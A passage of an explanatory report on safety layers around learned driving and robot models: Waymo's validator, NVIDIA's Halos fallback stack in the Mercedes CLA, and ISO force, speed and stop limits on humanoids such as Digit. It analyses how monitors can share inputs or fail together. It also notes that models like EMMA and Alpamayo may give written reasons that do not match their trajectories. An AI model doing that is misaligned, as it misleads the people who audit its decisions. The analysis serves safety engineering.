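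Waymo (2024) showed EMMA yielding to a dog on the road, although nobody had trained it to detect dogs. Hwang and colleagues also found that EMMA described lanes more accurately, by up to 10% on some measures, when they added punctuation and redundant words to the text format. They attribute this sensitivity to formatting to Gemini's pretraining on language, which also helped EMMA respond to the dog.

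Waymo's later design addresses several of the limits that Hwang and colleagues list for EMMA. EMMA takes in at most four frames, so it has little memory. It cannot use lidar or radar, since pretrained language models rarely have encoders for them and far less training data exists for those sensors than for cameras. It can also produce a trajectory without first listing the objects it has detected, which leaves a checker in the car, or an investigator afterwards, with little to examine. Engineers can have EMMA output objects and reasons too, but Hwang and colleagues don't guarantee that these will match the trajectory.

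EMMA is also slow. A faster variant, with shorter outputs and no written reasoning, produced three plans per second, so a car travelling at 15 m/s would cover 5 metres between plans. The reasoning that this variant omits had improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. The paper's examples of failure include a case where EMMA missed an oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to move left, towards that vehicle's side of the road.

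Waymo presented EMMA as research and said it faced challenges "as a standalone model for driving". EVMagz's *Waymo Introduces Research Model EMMA for Autonomous Driving* reported that EMMA was not running in the company's vehicles. Vanhoucke's 2025 talk, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, showed it alongside other Waymo research models. Waymo's *Behind the Innovation* introduced the system intended for the company's cars under a different name, the Waymo Foundation Model. Like EMMA, one part of that system works from camera images, learned from Gemini and was further trained on driving data. But Waymo's 2025 and 2026 accounts of the deployed system do not mention EMMA, so these similarities are not evidence that EMMA's weights are in the cars.

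### The Waymo Foundation Model

In December 2025, Waymo described a driving model with three parts. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects and their meaning, along with learned numerical features. The driving vision-language model uses camera images to handle rare or confusing scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. Both parts feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces maps, generates trajectories for the car and outputs "signals for trajectory validation".

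Waymo trains these parts together, end to end, so that an error in the final trajectory can correct the encoder as well. Unlike a pure end-to-end model, the system also produces explicit objects and road elements, which Waymo says allow safety checks while the car is driving. Suppose a cyclist is wobbling at the edge of the lane. The encoder lists a cyclist with a position and a speed, and its numerical features may also carry information about the wobble. The decoder can use both. A separate checker can easily compare the planned path with the cyclist's listed position, which it could not do with EMMA's bare trajectory. The features would be much harder to use in a check, since no one can readily tell what each number stands for.

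The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The onboard students have the same overall structure as the Foundation Model. Inherited behaviour may therefore get into the car both through the onboard vision-language model and through the other student components, which learned from a Gemini-trained teacher. If Waymo removed the vision-language model from its cars, some of what Gemini learned might well remain.

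### The validation layer

Another component checks the trajectory that the student models propose. In the December post, Waymo called this component a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer". In August 2026, Waymo described it more specifically as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every proposed trajectory and acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision. It checks trajectories against physical constraints and traffic law.

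Some of those checks are easier to express as formulas than others. A formula can determine whether the tyres can hold a planned curve at a planned speed, but whether a car may cross a solid line to get round a delivery van depends on what the van is doing, local law and oncoming traffic. Waymo says the layer incorporates reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". The term "rule-based" therefore fairly describes what the layer enforces, but only part of how it works.

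Waymo does not explain which part is learned. A learned component might decide whether a rule applies and leave the rest to a fixed limit. A mistake by that component could then switch off a traffic rule, but the limits on braking and cornering would stay as they were. Alternatively, the learned component might estimate the risk of a collision by itself, possibly with no fixed limit to back up the estimate.

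A partly learned validator is hard to reconcile with a general distrust of learned components. Waymo says it uses the layer because pure end-to-end networks, which some rivals favour, risk failures that engineers cannot explain. That objection would apply equally to a network never trained on text, so the validator is weak evidence about Waymo's view of inherited behaviour, even though Waymo calls it "non-negotiable" for driving without a human.

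After a rejection, the car might take the next-best trajectory from the same decoder, hand over to a simpler planner or brake to a stop. Waymo's phrase "hard backstop" could mean any of these, so an outsider cannot tell whether the design meets the conditions of the Simplex theorems. Whatever the fallback, a layer with learned parts would need measurements to support it, such as how often it rejects good plans and passes bad ones. Waymo gives no such figures in these posts.

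### How independent the validator is

Waymo describes its safety layer as "separate" and "independent", but the world decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. The December post does not define these signals, and the two most natural readings have different consequences.

If the signals describe the scene, including where the other cars are and what they will probably do next, the planner and the validator rely on the same perception. This design would protect well against planning mistakes but poorly against objects the encoder has missed.

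The signals could also be judgements, such as a score for how safe each trajectory is. The network that proposed a path would then also help to score it, and a planning error could affect both the path and the score. Training might reduce this problem, since recognising a bad plan is often easier for a network than producing a good one, but the path and the score would still depend on the same features.

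Waymo may well give the validator other inputs too, such as lidar points that bypass the encoder. But Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip that runs neural networks on the raw lidar, radar and camera streams before the main models receive them. If the validator's data also pass through that chip, they have already gone through learned processing before they reach the validator.

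The same post describes the onboard computer as "two independent engines". They normally share the work, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over. This protects against a dead chip or a loose connector, but it would not protect against a mistake in a network's weights, because a copy of the network on the other engine would make the same mistake. Waymo does not specify where the validation layer runs, so it is unclear whether a hardware fault could disable the planner and the validator together.

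Outside the car, Waymo also tests its driving software in a simulator and uses an AI "Critic" to search the simulations and road data for bad driving. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". But the simulator and the Critic are adapted from the same Foundation Model as the driving model. If that model represents people in wheelchairs poorly, for example, the simulator may render few of them convincingly and the Critic may fail to flag cases where the car passes one too closely. Waymo does have checks that do not rely on the model, including expert review, rider feedback, and its record of crashes and recalls.

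"Independent" therefore probably means that the validator is separate software that can reject a plan. This is useful, but much weaker than statistical independence, for which Waymo has published no evidence.

### A language model that gives hints

In the August post, Waymo says vision-language models reason well at a high level but are "too slow for real-time control" and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. In its system, the sensor fusion encoder handles the moment-to-moment driving, and the vision-language model supplies "hints", such as what a police officer at a crash site means by a hand signal.

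Two years earlier, Hwang and colleagues listed nearly the same weaknesses for EMMA, citing its latency and its lack of lidar and radar. Waymo has kept its language model out of fast control for reasons specific to this type of model. A general doubt about neural networks would not explain the division, because Waymo lets the sensor fusion encoder drive, and that is also a learned component. Waymo may doubt the backbone, or it may plan to have one model handle meaning and another handle distance.

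Waymo appears to doubt the backbone's speed and grasp of geometry, but it relies on the backbone to interpret the strangest situations a car encounters, where the car's ordinary training data are thinnest. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who wrote the August post, told Axios that even the best models hallucinate, so the company's confidence in those interpretations presumably has limits. He does not explain in the post how the car guards against a false hint.

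The vision-language model's hints may strongly influence the car's driving. They go into the world decoder, which learned during training how much weight to give them. If the hints were reliable in training, the decoder may follow them closely. Waymo mentions no fixed cap on their influence. The only restrictions it has disclosed are that the car can keep driving without waiting for a hint and that the validation layer checks the resulting trajectory like any other.

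How reliable a hint must be depends on what it lets the car do. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the hint makes the car more careful, and a false alarm only causes a detour. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is a harder case, because the correct action breaks an ordinary traffic rule and a car that misread the gesture would drive into crossing traffic. A validator that rigidly enforced the red light would leave the car stuck at the junction, so it needs information about the exception. If that information comes from the vision-language model, one misreading can corrupt both the plan and the check. If the validator recognises the officer's signal independently, Waymo has built a second check on what the scene means, and the "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" would make sense as part of it. Knowing which design Waymo uses would reveal more about how much it trusts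 the backbone than anything it has published about physical limits.

### NVIDIA's Halos design

NVIDIA uses the name Halos for a range of safety products, from training data and simulators to chips and an inspection laboratory. A diagram in a May 2025 product brief shows the part that concerns a moving car (NVIDIA, 2025). It places an end-to-end "foundation model" beside a "modular stack" with separate perception, prediction and planning. The labels around the end-to-end model include "safety guardrails" and "anomalies and uncertainty". In the diagram, the car's controls receive either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a "fallback plan".

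This is close to a Simplex system. The foundation model is the complex controller, the modular stack is the fallback, and something between them chooses which one drives. One difference is that the fallback is a complete driving system that detects objects, predicts traffic and plans a route through it, so verifying it is a far bigger task than verifying a controller that only brakes. Another difference is the basis for the choice. "Anomalies and uncertainty" suggests that NVIDIA also looks for signs that the model can't handle the situation, and there is no calculated boundary for this like the edge of a Simplex system's recoverable set.

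According to the brief, the testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system for cars, DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D. That grade covers the software that the driving models run on, not the models' driving decisions.

NVIDIA has since expanded the operating system into Halos OS. According to NVIDIA, the bottom layer isolates safety-critical functions so that a fault elsewhere cannot reach the vehicle's controls. A higher layer provides "safety guardrails for AI" through "deterministic, rule-based functions". A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to analyse and test. Its input can still be wrong, however, and NVIDIA places "world model perception" in the same layer as the rules.

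NVIDIA names four functions: automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning. Carmakers already fit all four to cars that people drive, so their presence is weak evidence of what NVIDIA thinks of its driving model. Only emergency braking normally acts on the car. The other three alert a driver, which is useful in a supervised car but of little use in a robotaxi, which has no driver to respond. NVIDIA indicates that the list is incomplete, and a robotaxi would need guardrails that can steer or stop the car by themselves.

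### The two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first production car with this arrangement. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end stack does the "core driving" while a "parallel classical safety stack" built on Halos adds redundancy and guardrails. The system is Level 2 and drives the car from one address to another, through city streets, while the driver supervises. The press sometimes calls it "Level 2++", a marketing term that doesn't change the driver's duty. Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, calls it "a very sophisticated level two system" in Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026).

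Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained in January 2026 how the car chooses between the stacks. According to TechInformed, he said that when the system is not very confident, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". According to Stellar Moments' unofficial summary of the speech, the classical stack took six to seven years to build, and engineers can trace its decisions completely.

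Switching based on confidence is risky if the confidence estimate comes from the driving model, because neural networks can be confident but wrong. For example, if the end-to-end model misjudged ten situations in a million and was unsure in eight of them, the evaluator would hand those eight to the classical stack. In the other two, where the model was confident, only a check that doesn't depend on confidence could help, such as emergency braking or a comparison with the objects that the classical stack has detected. NVIDIA's diagram includes both guardrails and uncertainty, so the car probably has both kinds of check. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence or whether it is itself a learned model.

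NVIDIA promotes reasoning models on the ground that hand-written rules cannot cover every rare event. But the evaluator will tend to hand control to the rule-based classical stack in those same events, because that is where a learned model is most uncertain. This can still work if the classical stack only has to slow down and keep its distance until the scene becomes ordinary again. It would work less well if the car had to find its way through roadworks that neither stack could interpret. In the CLA, the driver is there to take over in such cases.

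Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes a 40-minute ride through the San José area in March 2026, with an NVIDIA driver on board. The car was essentially a standard production model. It used cameras and radar, had no detailed map and ran on a single Orin, one of NVIDIA's chips for cars. NVIDIA's staff confirmed that the end-to-end and classical stacks were running in parallel. They also said that when a tree hides the stop sign at a junction, the car can work out from the road markings and lane shape that it should stop.

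The two stacks run on one chip and may share cameras, so a single fault could make both fail (a common-cause failure). This is less serious in a Level 2 car, because the driver can take over. NVIDIA's staff said that a Level 4 version would add lidar and could use two of the newer Thor chips.

IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026) describes that more demanding design for a future robotaxi. The S-Class is to have redundant computers, a mix of cameras, radar and lidar, and again a classical stack alongside the AI. So without a driver, NVIDIA adds hardware but still pairs the same two software stacks. Legal and certification requirements would produce much the same pattern. Such a car is still some way off. TradingPedia's *Mercedes Deepens NVIDIA Alliance for Auto-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that Mercedes and NVIDIA extended their partnership in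 October 2026 without giving a launch date, and that they treat Level 4 as a future goal.

### Whether Alpamayo drives the car

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of vision-language-action models for driving, and much of the coverage gives the impression that it drives the CLA. *Nvidia's Alpamayo AI platform for autonomous cars* (Kundu) calls the CLA the first passenger car to "feature" Alpamayo. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes Huang saying that Alpamayo is trained "from camera-in to actuation-out". TechInformed describes the car's two stacks as Alpamayo and a rule-based fallback.

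In its written statements, however, NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as teachers for other models. When it released the first ones in January 2026, it said they serve this purpose "rather than running directly in-vehicle". NVIDIA's reference page, *LLM Info*, calls them "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Carmakers can distil them into smaller models that run on the Thor chip. NVIDIA's *What Are The Best Tools For Using A Large Reasoning AV Model* (May 2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 in the same way and notes that its weights are for non-commercial use.

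The size of NVIDIA's model makes this plausible. It has a vision-language backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an "action expert" of 2.3 billion, which together turn images from up to four cameras into a trajectory of 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes training in stages. The developers first improve the backbone's understanding of driving scenes, then teach it to output actions, and finally strengthen its reasoning and align its outputs.

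Alpamayo 1 writes out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examined NVIDIA's published code and found that this reasoning step causes the most delay, followed by the step that generates the actions. NVIDIA uses distillation to get around the delay. Waymo also distils its models, and it uses its slow model's output to guide a faster one. Teacher models are getting larger. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA also designed as a teacher, has 32 billion parameters, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*.

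The CLA therefore most likely runs a smaller model than the published Alpamayo models. It is uncertain how much that smaller model learned from Alpamayo. The student models on NVIDIA's reference page run on Thor, whereas the car in San José had Orin. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reported in January that smaller versions would "eventually" run in cars, and Huang promised that updates would bring newer versions of Alpamayo to the CLA.

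NVIDIA's product names have since made the question harder to settle. By October 2026 the company was selling its complete driving software as the "Alpamayo Stack", so a car can now be said to run Alpamayo without containing any of the published models. At its Berlin conference NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, whose name suggests a model for use inside vehicles. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs an "Alpamayo AI driving model" with "independent safety checks", which seems to imply that the two run together in the car.

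A student that learns only from a teacher's trajectories may have no language backbone. It could still brake for a ball rolling into the road because the teacher did, without being able to put the reason into words. It could also copy the teacher's mistakes. NVIDIA advertises Alpamayo's written explanations as a way to inspect and audit its decisions, but if a student cannot produce them, the car's safety checks would have only the trajectory to examine. Even a model that does write explanations may state a reason that does not match the path that follows, as Hwang and colleagues cautioned about EMMA.

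### Final authority in the two designs

Both companies let a learned model propose a trajectory and let something else refuse it. They differ in what stands behind the refusal.

| | Waymo's robotaxis | Mercedes-Benz CLA with NVIDIA software |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| What proposes the trajectory | Student models distilled from the Waymo Foundation Model | An end-to-end model, with a classical stack in parallel |
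| Disclosed role of the language backbone | Gives semantic hints; too slow for real-time control | Teaches smaller models outside the car; its share in the CLA's model is unclear |
| What can refuse the trajectory | A partly learned validation layer | An evaluator, with rule-based guardrails |
| What the layer checks | Physical limits, traffic law, risk of collision | The system's confidence and its "defined safety parameters" |
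| What happens after a refusal | Undisclosed | The classical stack takes over |
| Who can overrule everything | No human in the car | The driver |

Among the components Waymo has described, the validation layer is the final check on a trajectory. In the CLA, the final check is the driver, who is supposed to be watching and may catch mistakes that NVIDIA's evaluator misses. Waymo has to get the same protection from software, which may be why it relies so heavily on the validator and wants one that can interpret traffic law.

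NVIDIA has disclosed that the CLA has a complete second driving system as a fallback, but not what triggers it beyond low confidence. Waymo names the grounds on which its validator rejects a plan, but not what the car does next. Neither company has explained which inputs the model and the safety layer share. NVIDIA also has not explained what happens when its components disagree, for example when the evaluator accepts the end-to-end plan but the emergency braking system does not.

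NVIDIA's diagram with guardrails and a modular fallback dates from May 2025, about half a year before the Alpamayo-R1 paper. When NVIDIA presented its reasoning models in January 2026, the arrangement around the driving model was recognisably the same. This is weak evidence that worry about the language backbone was not the main reason for the safety layer. If it had been, NVIDIA might have added new checks for the reasoning models, such as a test of whether the written reasoning fits the trajectory. But the company could have changed its thresholds without redrawing a marketing diagram.

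A log of interventions sorted by cause would be better evidence. Both companies presumably have one, because they could not tune their safety layers without it. If most rejected plans involved late braking or tight gaps, the layer would be correcting ordinary errors that any learned planner might make. If the layer often rejected plans based on a nonexistent object or a misread gesture, or if rejections jumped after engineers changed the backbone, that would suggest the backbone was causing the errors.

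## Force, speed and stop limits on humanoid robots

In Waymo's robotaxis and the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the safety layer mostly checks a planned path through traffic. On humanoid robots, much of the conventional safety equipment works closer to the motors, where it caps force and speed, keeps the machine away from people, or stops it. These limits work the same way whether a VLA or hand-written code chose the movement, so by themselves they are weak evidence of how far engineers trust a backbone. Designs in which a neural network decides when a limit applies are stronger evidence.

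### How fast a robot may touch someone

Engineers who want robots and people to share a workspace often start from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots from the international standards body ISO. It distinguishes transient contact, in which the person can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can trap a hand or an arm against something. Under a method called power and force limiting, a robot may touch people while it moves if it stays within the specification's force and pressure limits. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that this method lets companies run robots without fences.

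To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body region as a mass on a spring and the robot as a second mass that runs into it. The energy of their relative motion is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they approach each other and μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair,

μ = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H).

Here m_R is the robot's effective mass and m_H is the mass of the body region. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. If all the energy of the collision goes into the spring, the force stays within its limit as long as

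v ≤ F_max / √(μk).

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) quotes this as the specification's formula for transient contact.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a permissible force of 140 N for the chest. A higher force is permitted in a brief impact than in a sustained push. For the back of the hand, the soft-skins paper gives 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that. Doubling the chest limit in the same way gives 280 N for a brief impact. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kg, the reduced mass μ is 13.3 kg and the permitted speed is 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.485 m/s, roughly a third of walking pace. The impact energy is about 1.6 joules, as much as a one-kilogram object gains in a fall of 16 centimetres.

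The robot has to keep to this speed before it touches anyone, because the force in the example peaks about 36 milliseconds after first contact. Early designs stopped the robot once its motor currents indicated a collision, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), they reacted too slowly to reduce the first spike in force by much. A VLA would be slower still, and at the 384 milliseconds per action chunk that Yu and colleagues measured, it could not respond until the collision was over.

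The robot's effective mass matters a good deal, and the specification allows engineers to calculate it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. The table uses the same chest values throughout and changes only the robot. It includes Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

| Effective mass of the robot | Example | Permitted speed at the chest |
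|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | a very light arm | 0.84 m/s |
| 20 kg | the robot in the example | 0.485 m/s |
| 65 kg | half of Digit 5 | 0.36 m/s |
| 129 kg | all of Digit 5 | 0.32 m/s |
| unlimited | a moving wall | 0.28 m/s |

ISO wrote the specification for industrial robots, and half the moving mass is a rough estimate for an arm on a fixed base. A walking robot moves its whole body, so the fourth row is probably the better guide to Digit 5. In this model, heavy robots could still touch people safely, but only at very low speeds. A 2024 draft of a related ISO standard has a simpler rule with a similar result. According to *A General Safety Framework*, the draft's reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe.

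Researchers often replace the fixed estimate of an arm's effective mass with a more careful measure, its "reflected" mass, which varies with direction and posture. A lower value permits a higher speed, but the calculation needs more information. *A General Safety Framework* describes one such method, which assumes that the person stands still and that the system knows the person's pose and where contact will occur. A cruder fixed speed cap requires none of these assumptions.

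Pressure can be a stricter limit than force. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the example of a robot with 23.9 kg of moving parts touching a person's chest over one square centimetre. The pressure limit allows 240 N, compared with 280 N under the force limit, and the permitted speed is 0.50 m/s. Halving the contact area would halve the permitted speed. An arm holding a screwdriver would therefore have to move much more slowly than one holding a cardboard box, and the safety layer can apply the right limit only if it has data on which object the arm is holding.

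The force limits are based on tests with people. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) applied impacts and pinches to more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and an algometer, a device that presses with a measured force. It used the results to calculate limits for all 29 body parts in the specification. ISO expects the specification's values to change in future editions.

These limits make it possible to check a robot's safety by measurement. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review, describes ISO's approach as functional, meaning that a robot is safe if it stays within limits on factors such as force, speed, energy or space that keep the risk to people acceptably low. This approach works well for bumps and squeezes but does little to prevent burns when a robot hands a child a cup of boiling water at 0.2 m/s.

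### Keeping a distance

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot measures its distance from the nearest person and slows or stops in time to avoid contact. It must keep at least the protective separation distance, which ISO defines as the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part and any person in the shared workspace.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes evenly for 0.5 seconds. In those 0.6 seconds the person covers 0.96 metres, while the robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts braking and 0.25 metres while it brakes. The two must be at least 1.31 metres apart when the system begins to react, plus a margin for sensor errors and for an outstretched arm. If the robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop because it has to take another step first,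 the distance before adding the margin grows to 3.41 metres.

A robot that has to stop whenever a person is within 3.41 metres would stand still for much of the day in a busy warehouse aisle. Engineers can reduce these stops by combining the two methods. In the design described in *Safe physical HRI*, the robot slows to 0.42 m/s when a person comes within 0.73 metres. It is then allowed to make contact because that speed is below the 0.50 m/s limit. *A General Safety Framework* describes other work in which the robot switches between the methods according to distance.

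A permanent speed cap protects people even when no sensor detects them, but separation monitoring gives no protection if the system misses someone. This reliance on detection is the main reason that robots working outside fences have neural networks in their safety layer.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous for a biped

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop, which cuts their power immediately, makes it fall. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its feet and it falls like a stiff pole, its lean roughly doubles every fifth of a second. A 129 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 1,000 joules, more than 600 times the energy in the chest example. A person standing nearby would not absorb all of that energy, but an emergency stop that makes the robot fall on someone is clearly worse than one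 that takes a second longer.

A category 1 stop reduces this danger by leaving the power on until the robot is still. But the robot needs working motors, joint sensors and balance software to come to rest on its feet, and a failure in one of these may have triggered the stop. In Simplex terms, the fallback is now a balance controller, and the recoverable states are those from which it can still bring the robot to rest. A robot may already be outside those states if someone has pushed it hard or it has stepped on a loose pallet.

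### How Agility added safety functions to Digit

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid that moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. In *Built for the Real World*, the company admits that safety was far from a priority when it was an academic research team, because the team built robots only for its own use. That changed when it began deploying robots for commercial customers, including Amazon in 2023.

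By the third generation of Digit, the only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. It worked only if a person noticed the problem and pressed the button, and the signal reached the robot.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, which connected Digit to the safety equipment around it. This created a new hazard, because the system followed the older rule for machines that losing the signal should cut the power. If communication with the robot failed, Digit fell.

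Next, Agility put a safety controller on the robot itself. This programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated industrial computer that runs simple control logic, can step in if Digit's main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), the PLC provides safety functions at performance level d. Agility also added the category 1 stop, so losing the connection now triggers a controlled stop instead of a fall.

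Agility Robotics' Digit sends safety signals over an ordinary industrial network using a protocol called Fail Safe over EtherCAT. Because the network may lose or corrupt messages, the protocol adds checks to each one. A device that receives no valid message in time goes to its safe state. A March 2025 announcement from the company also lists an emergency stop button on the robot and another on a wireless handset.

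Despite these measures, Agility did not consider people around Digit safe enough, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The performance level helps explain why. It covers functions such as recognising and passing on a stop signal, but Agility does not explain which controller keeps Digit upright during the stop or what grade, if any, that controller has.

Agility links these changes to the robot's body and communications and to its customers' sites, and none of them to a new model. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* calls the network that coordinates Digit's legs, arms and torso a foundation model, but Agility developed that network with NVIDIA's simulation tools, and the term does not imply a language backbone. Digit's safety history therefore fits the certification explanation, or a general caution about software, better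 than it fits doubts about what a model inherits from internet data.

### Digit 5 and work outside the barriers

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work near people without barriers. The commercial reason is that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls, as Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, points out in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

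The company calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot works in the same space as people but at a safe distance. This is closer to separation monitoring than to force limiting. Under the contact formula, a robot of Digit 5's weight would be limited to about 0.32 m/s where it could hit a person's chest, which is too slow for most warehouse work. Headlines about the robot working "alongside" or "beside" people can therefore wrongly suggest that it can bump into them harmlessly at normal working speeds.

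Agility Robotics' Digit 5 moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and it can fold its legs and sit down when someone comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass, so a fall releases less energy. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, contrasts this with a robot that shuts off and needs a restart. Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers the responses.

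Agility uses AI algorithms and several kinds of vision-based sensor to detect people. An interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes the task as recognising that the thing in the aisle is a human and not a stone pillar. A robot that sits down for people but walks round pillars must distinguish between them. A simple laser scanner could stop the robot for both without making that distinction, but a robot that stopped for every pillar would get little done.

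The detector is now part of the safety layer, so if it misses a person, the robot could keep moving at full speed. Agility proposes that developers measure how well such a model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and then keep monitoring it in use, since conditions may change and performance may drift. These are sensible requirements, but Agility has not published a miss rate for the detector. Digit 5 also doesn't fit well with the earlier explanation that companies add safety layers because they doubt all learned components, since we would then expect the layers to contain little machine learning.

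Agility is also adding safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a partnership with FORT Robotics, which makes safety communication equipment. The partnership includes a handheld stop device for a human manager and systems that give a robot information from beyond its own sensors. If a robot's detector misses someone, the manager can still stop the robot, but only if they are watching it, which becomes less likely as the fleet grows.

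This design has no operating record yet. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites, but earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are evidence that Digit can do its job but not that its person detection works. Early access to Digit 5 should begin in the first half of 2027, with general sales by the end of that year. The planned ISO standard for robots that balance actively was still in committee in September 2026. Claims Journal says legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

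### Soft bodies and learned controllers at other makers

Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, runs its robots on a VLA called Helix. Figure said in February 2025 that a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times per second, and a much smaller network turns the result into upper-body movements 200 times per second. In January 2026 Figure added a third network, which handles balance and whole-body movement 1,000 times per second and replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. Many robots use conventional controllers at this level. Running quickly does not make the network a force limit, but the motor drives below it can still cap current and torque. Figure also covers its newest robot in soft fabric, with foam where joints could pinch a finger.

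1X, which sells a home robot called NEO, puts more emphasis on the robot's body. NEO weighs about 30 kg, its motors pull on tendons, and a soft polymer lattice covers its frame. If its whole mass counts as effective mass, the speed limit from the chest formula is about 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s for Digit 5. A fall would release less than a quarter as much energy as a fall by Digit 5 from the same height. A soft cover also raises the speed limit. One as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the limit for the 20 kg robot in the example from 0.485 to 0.69 m/s.

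Low mass and softness act as limiters that protect people even if the robot's sensors, software and policy all fail together, but they cannot stop it from leaving a towel on a stove. In 2025, 1X described Redwood, a vision-language network that runs on the robot. 1X's later "world model" first predicts a video of the task and then derives movements from it, so the term VLA suits Redwood better.

Boston Dynamics' Atlas is a heavier industrial robot, at about 90 kg. In 2025, the company and the Toyota Research Institute demonstrated Atlas with a "large behavior model", a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In January 2026, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind announced plans to bring DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models to Atlas. These include a VLA built on Gemini.

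Gemini Robotics can run on different robots, so its force and balance limits have to come from each robot's low-level controllers. DeepMind separately tests the model's judgement about dangerous instructions with its ASIMOV benchmarks. If Atlas runs a Gemini model, DeepMind trains the backbone, but Boston Dynamics is responsible for the robot that could hurt someone. DeepMind may update the backbone several times during the robot's life, so Boston Dynamics would want limits that hold for any model, such as a cap on torque, even if it trusted Gemini.

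These companies disclose much more about their models and materials than about their robots' force, speed and stop limits. A customer can't learn from a control rate, a soft cover or a body weight how much force a robot may apply to a person's hand, or the integrity level of the function that enforces that limit.

### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he accuses Figure of dismissing several of his concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

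He alleges that he warned top executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Newsio, 2025), and that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct written complaints. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gouge in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a product safety roadmap in connection with its search for investors.

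Figure denies the allegations. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will contest the suit. The press reports date from the days after the filing, before any court had ruled on the claims, and there seems to have been no coverage of a ruling since.

The alleged force is less unusual than it may sound, because any robot strong enough to lift a heavy box could probably injure someone badly at full speed, as could most factory arms. Safety depends on whether a limiter keeps force and speed down near people, including during a malfunction. If Gruendel's account is accurate, it is evidence about how Figure managed physical risk, and it would matter just as much for a robot with no VLA. It would also show that a company's published safety plans can differ from its internal practice.

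### Halos for Robotics and the muted forklift

NVIDIA has extended Halos, its range of safety products for cars, to robots. Halos for Robotics consists of a computer for the robot, an operating system, and example designs that developers can adapt.

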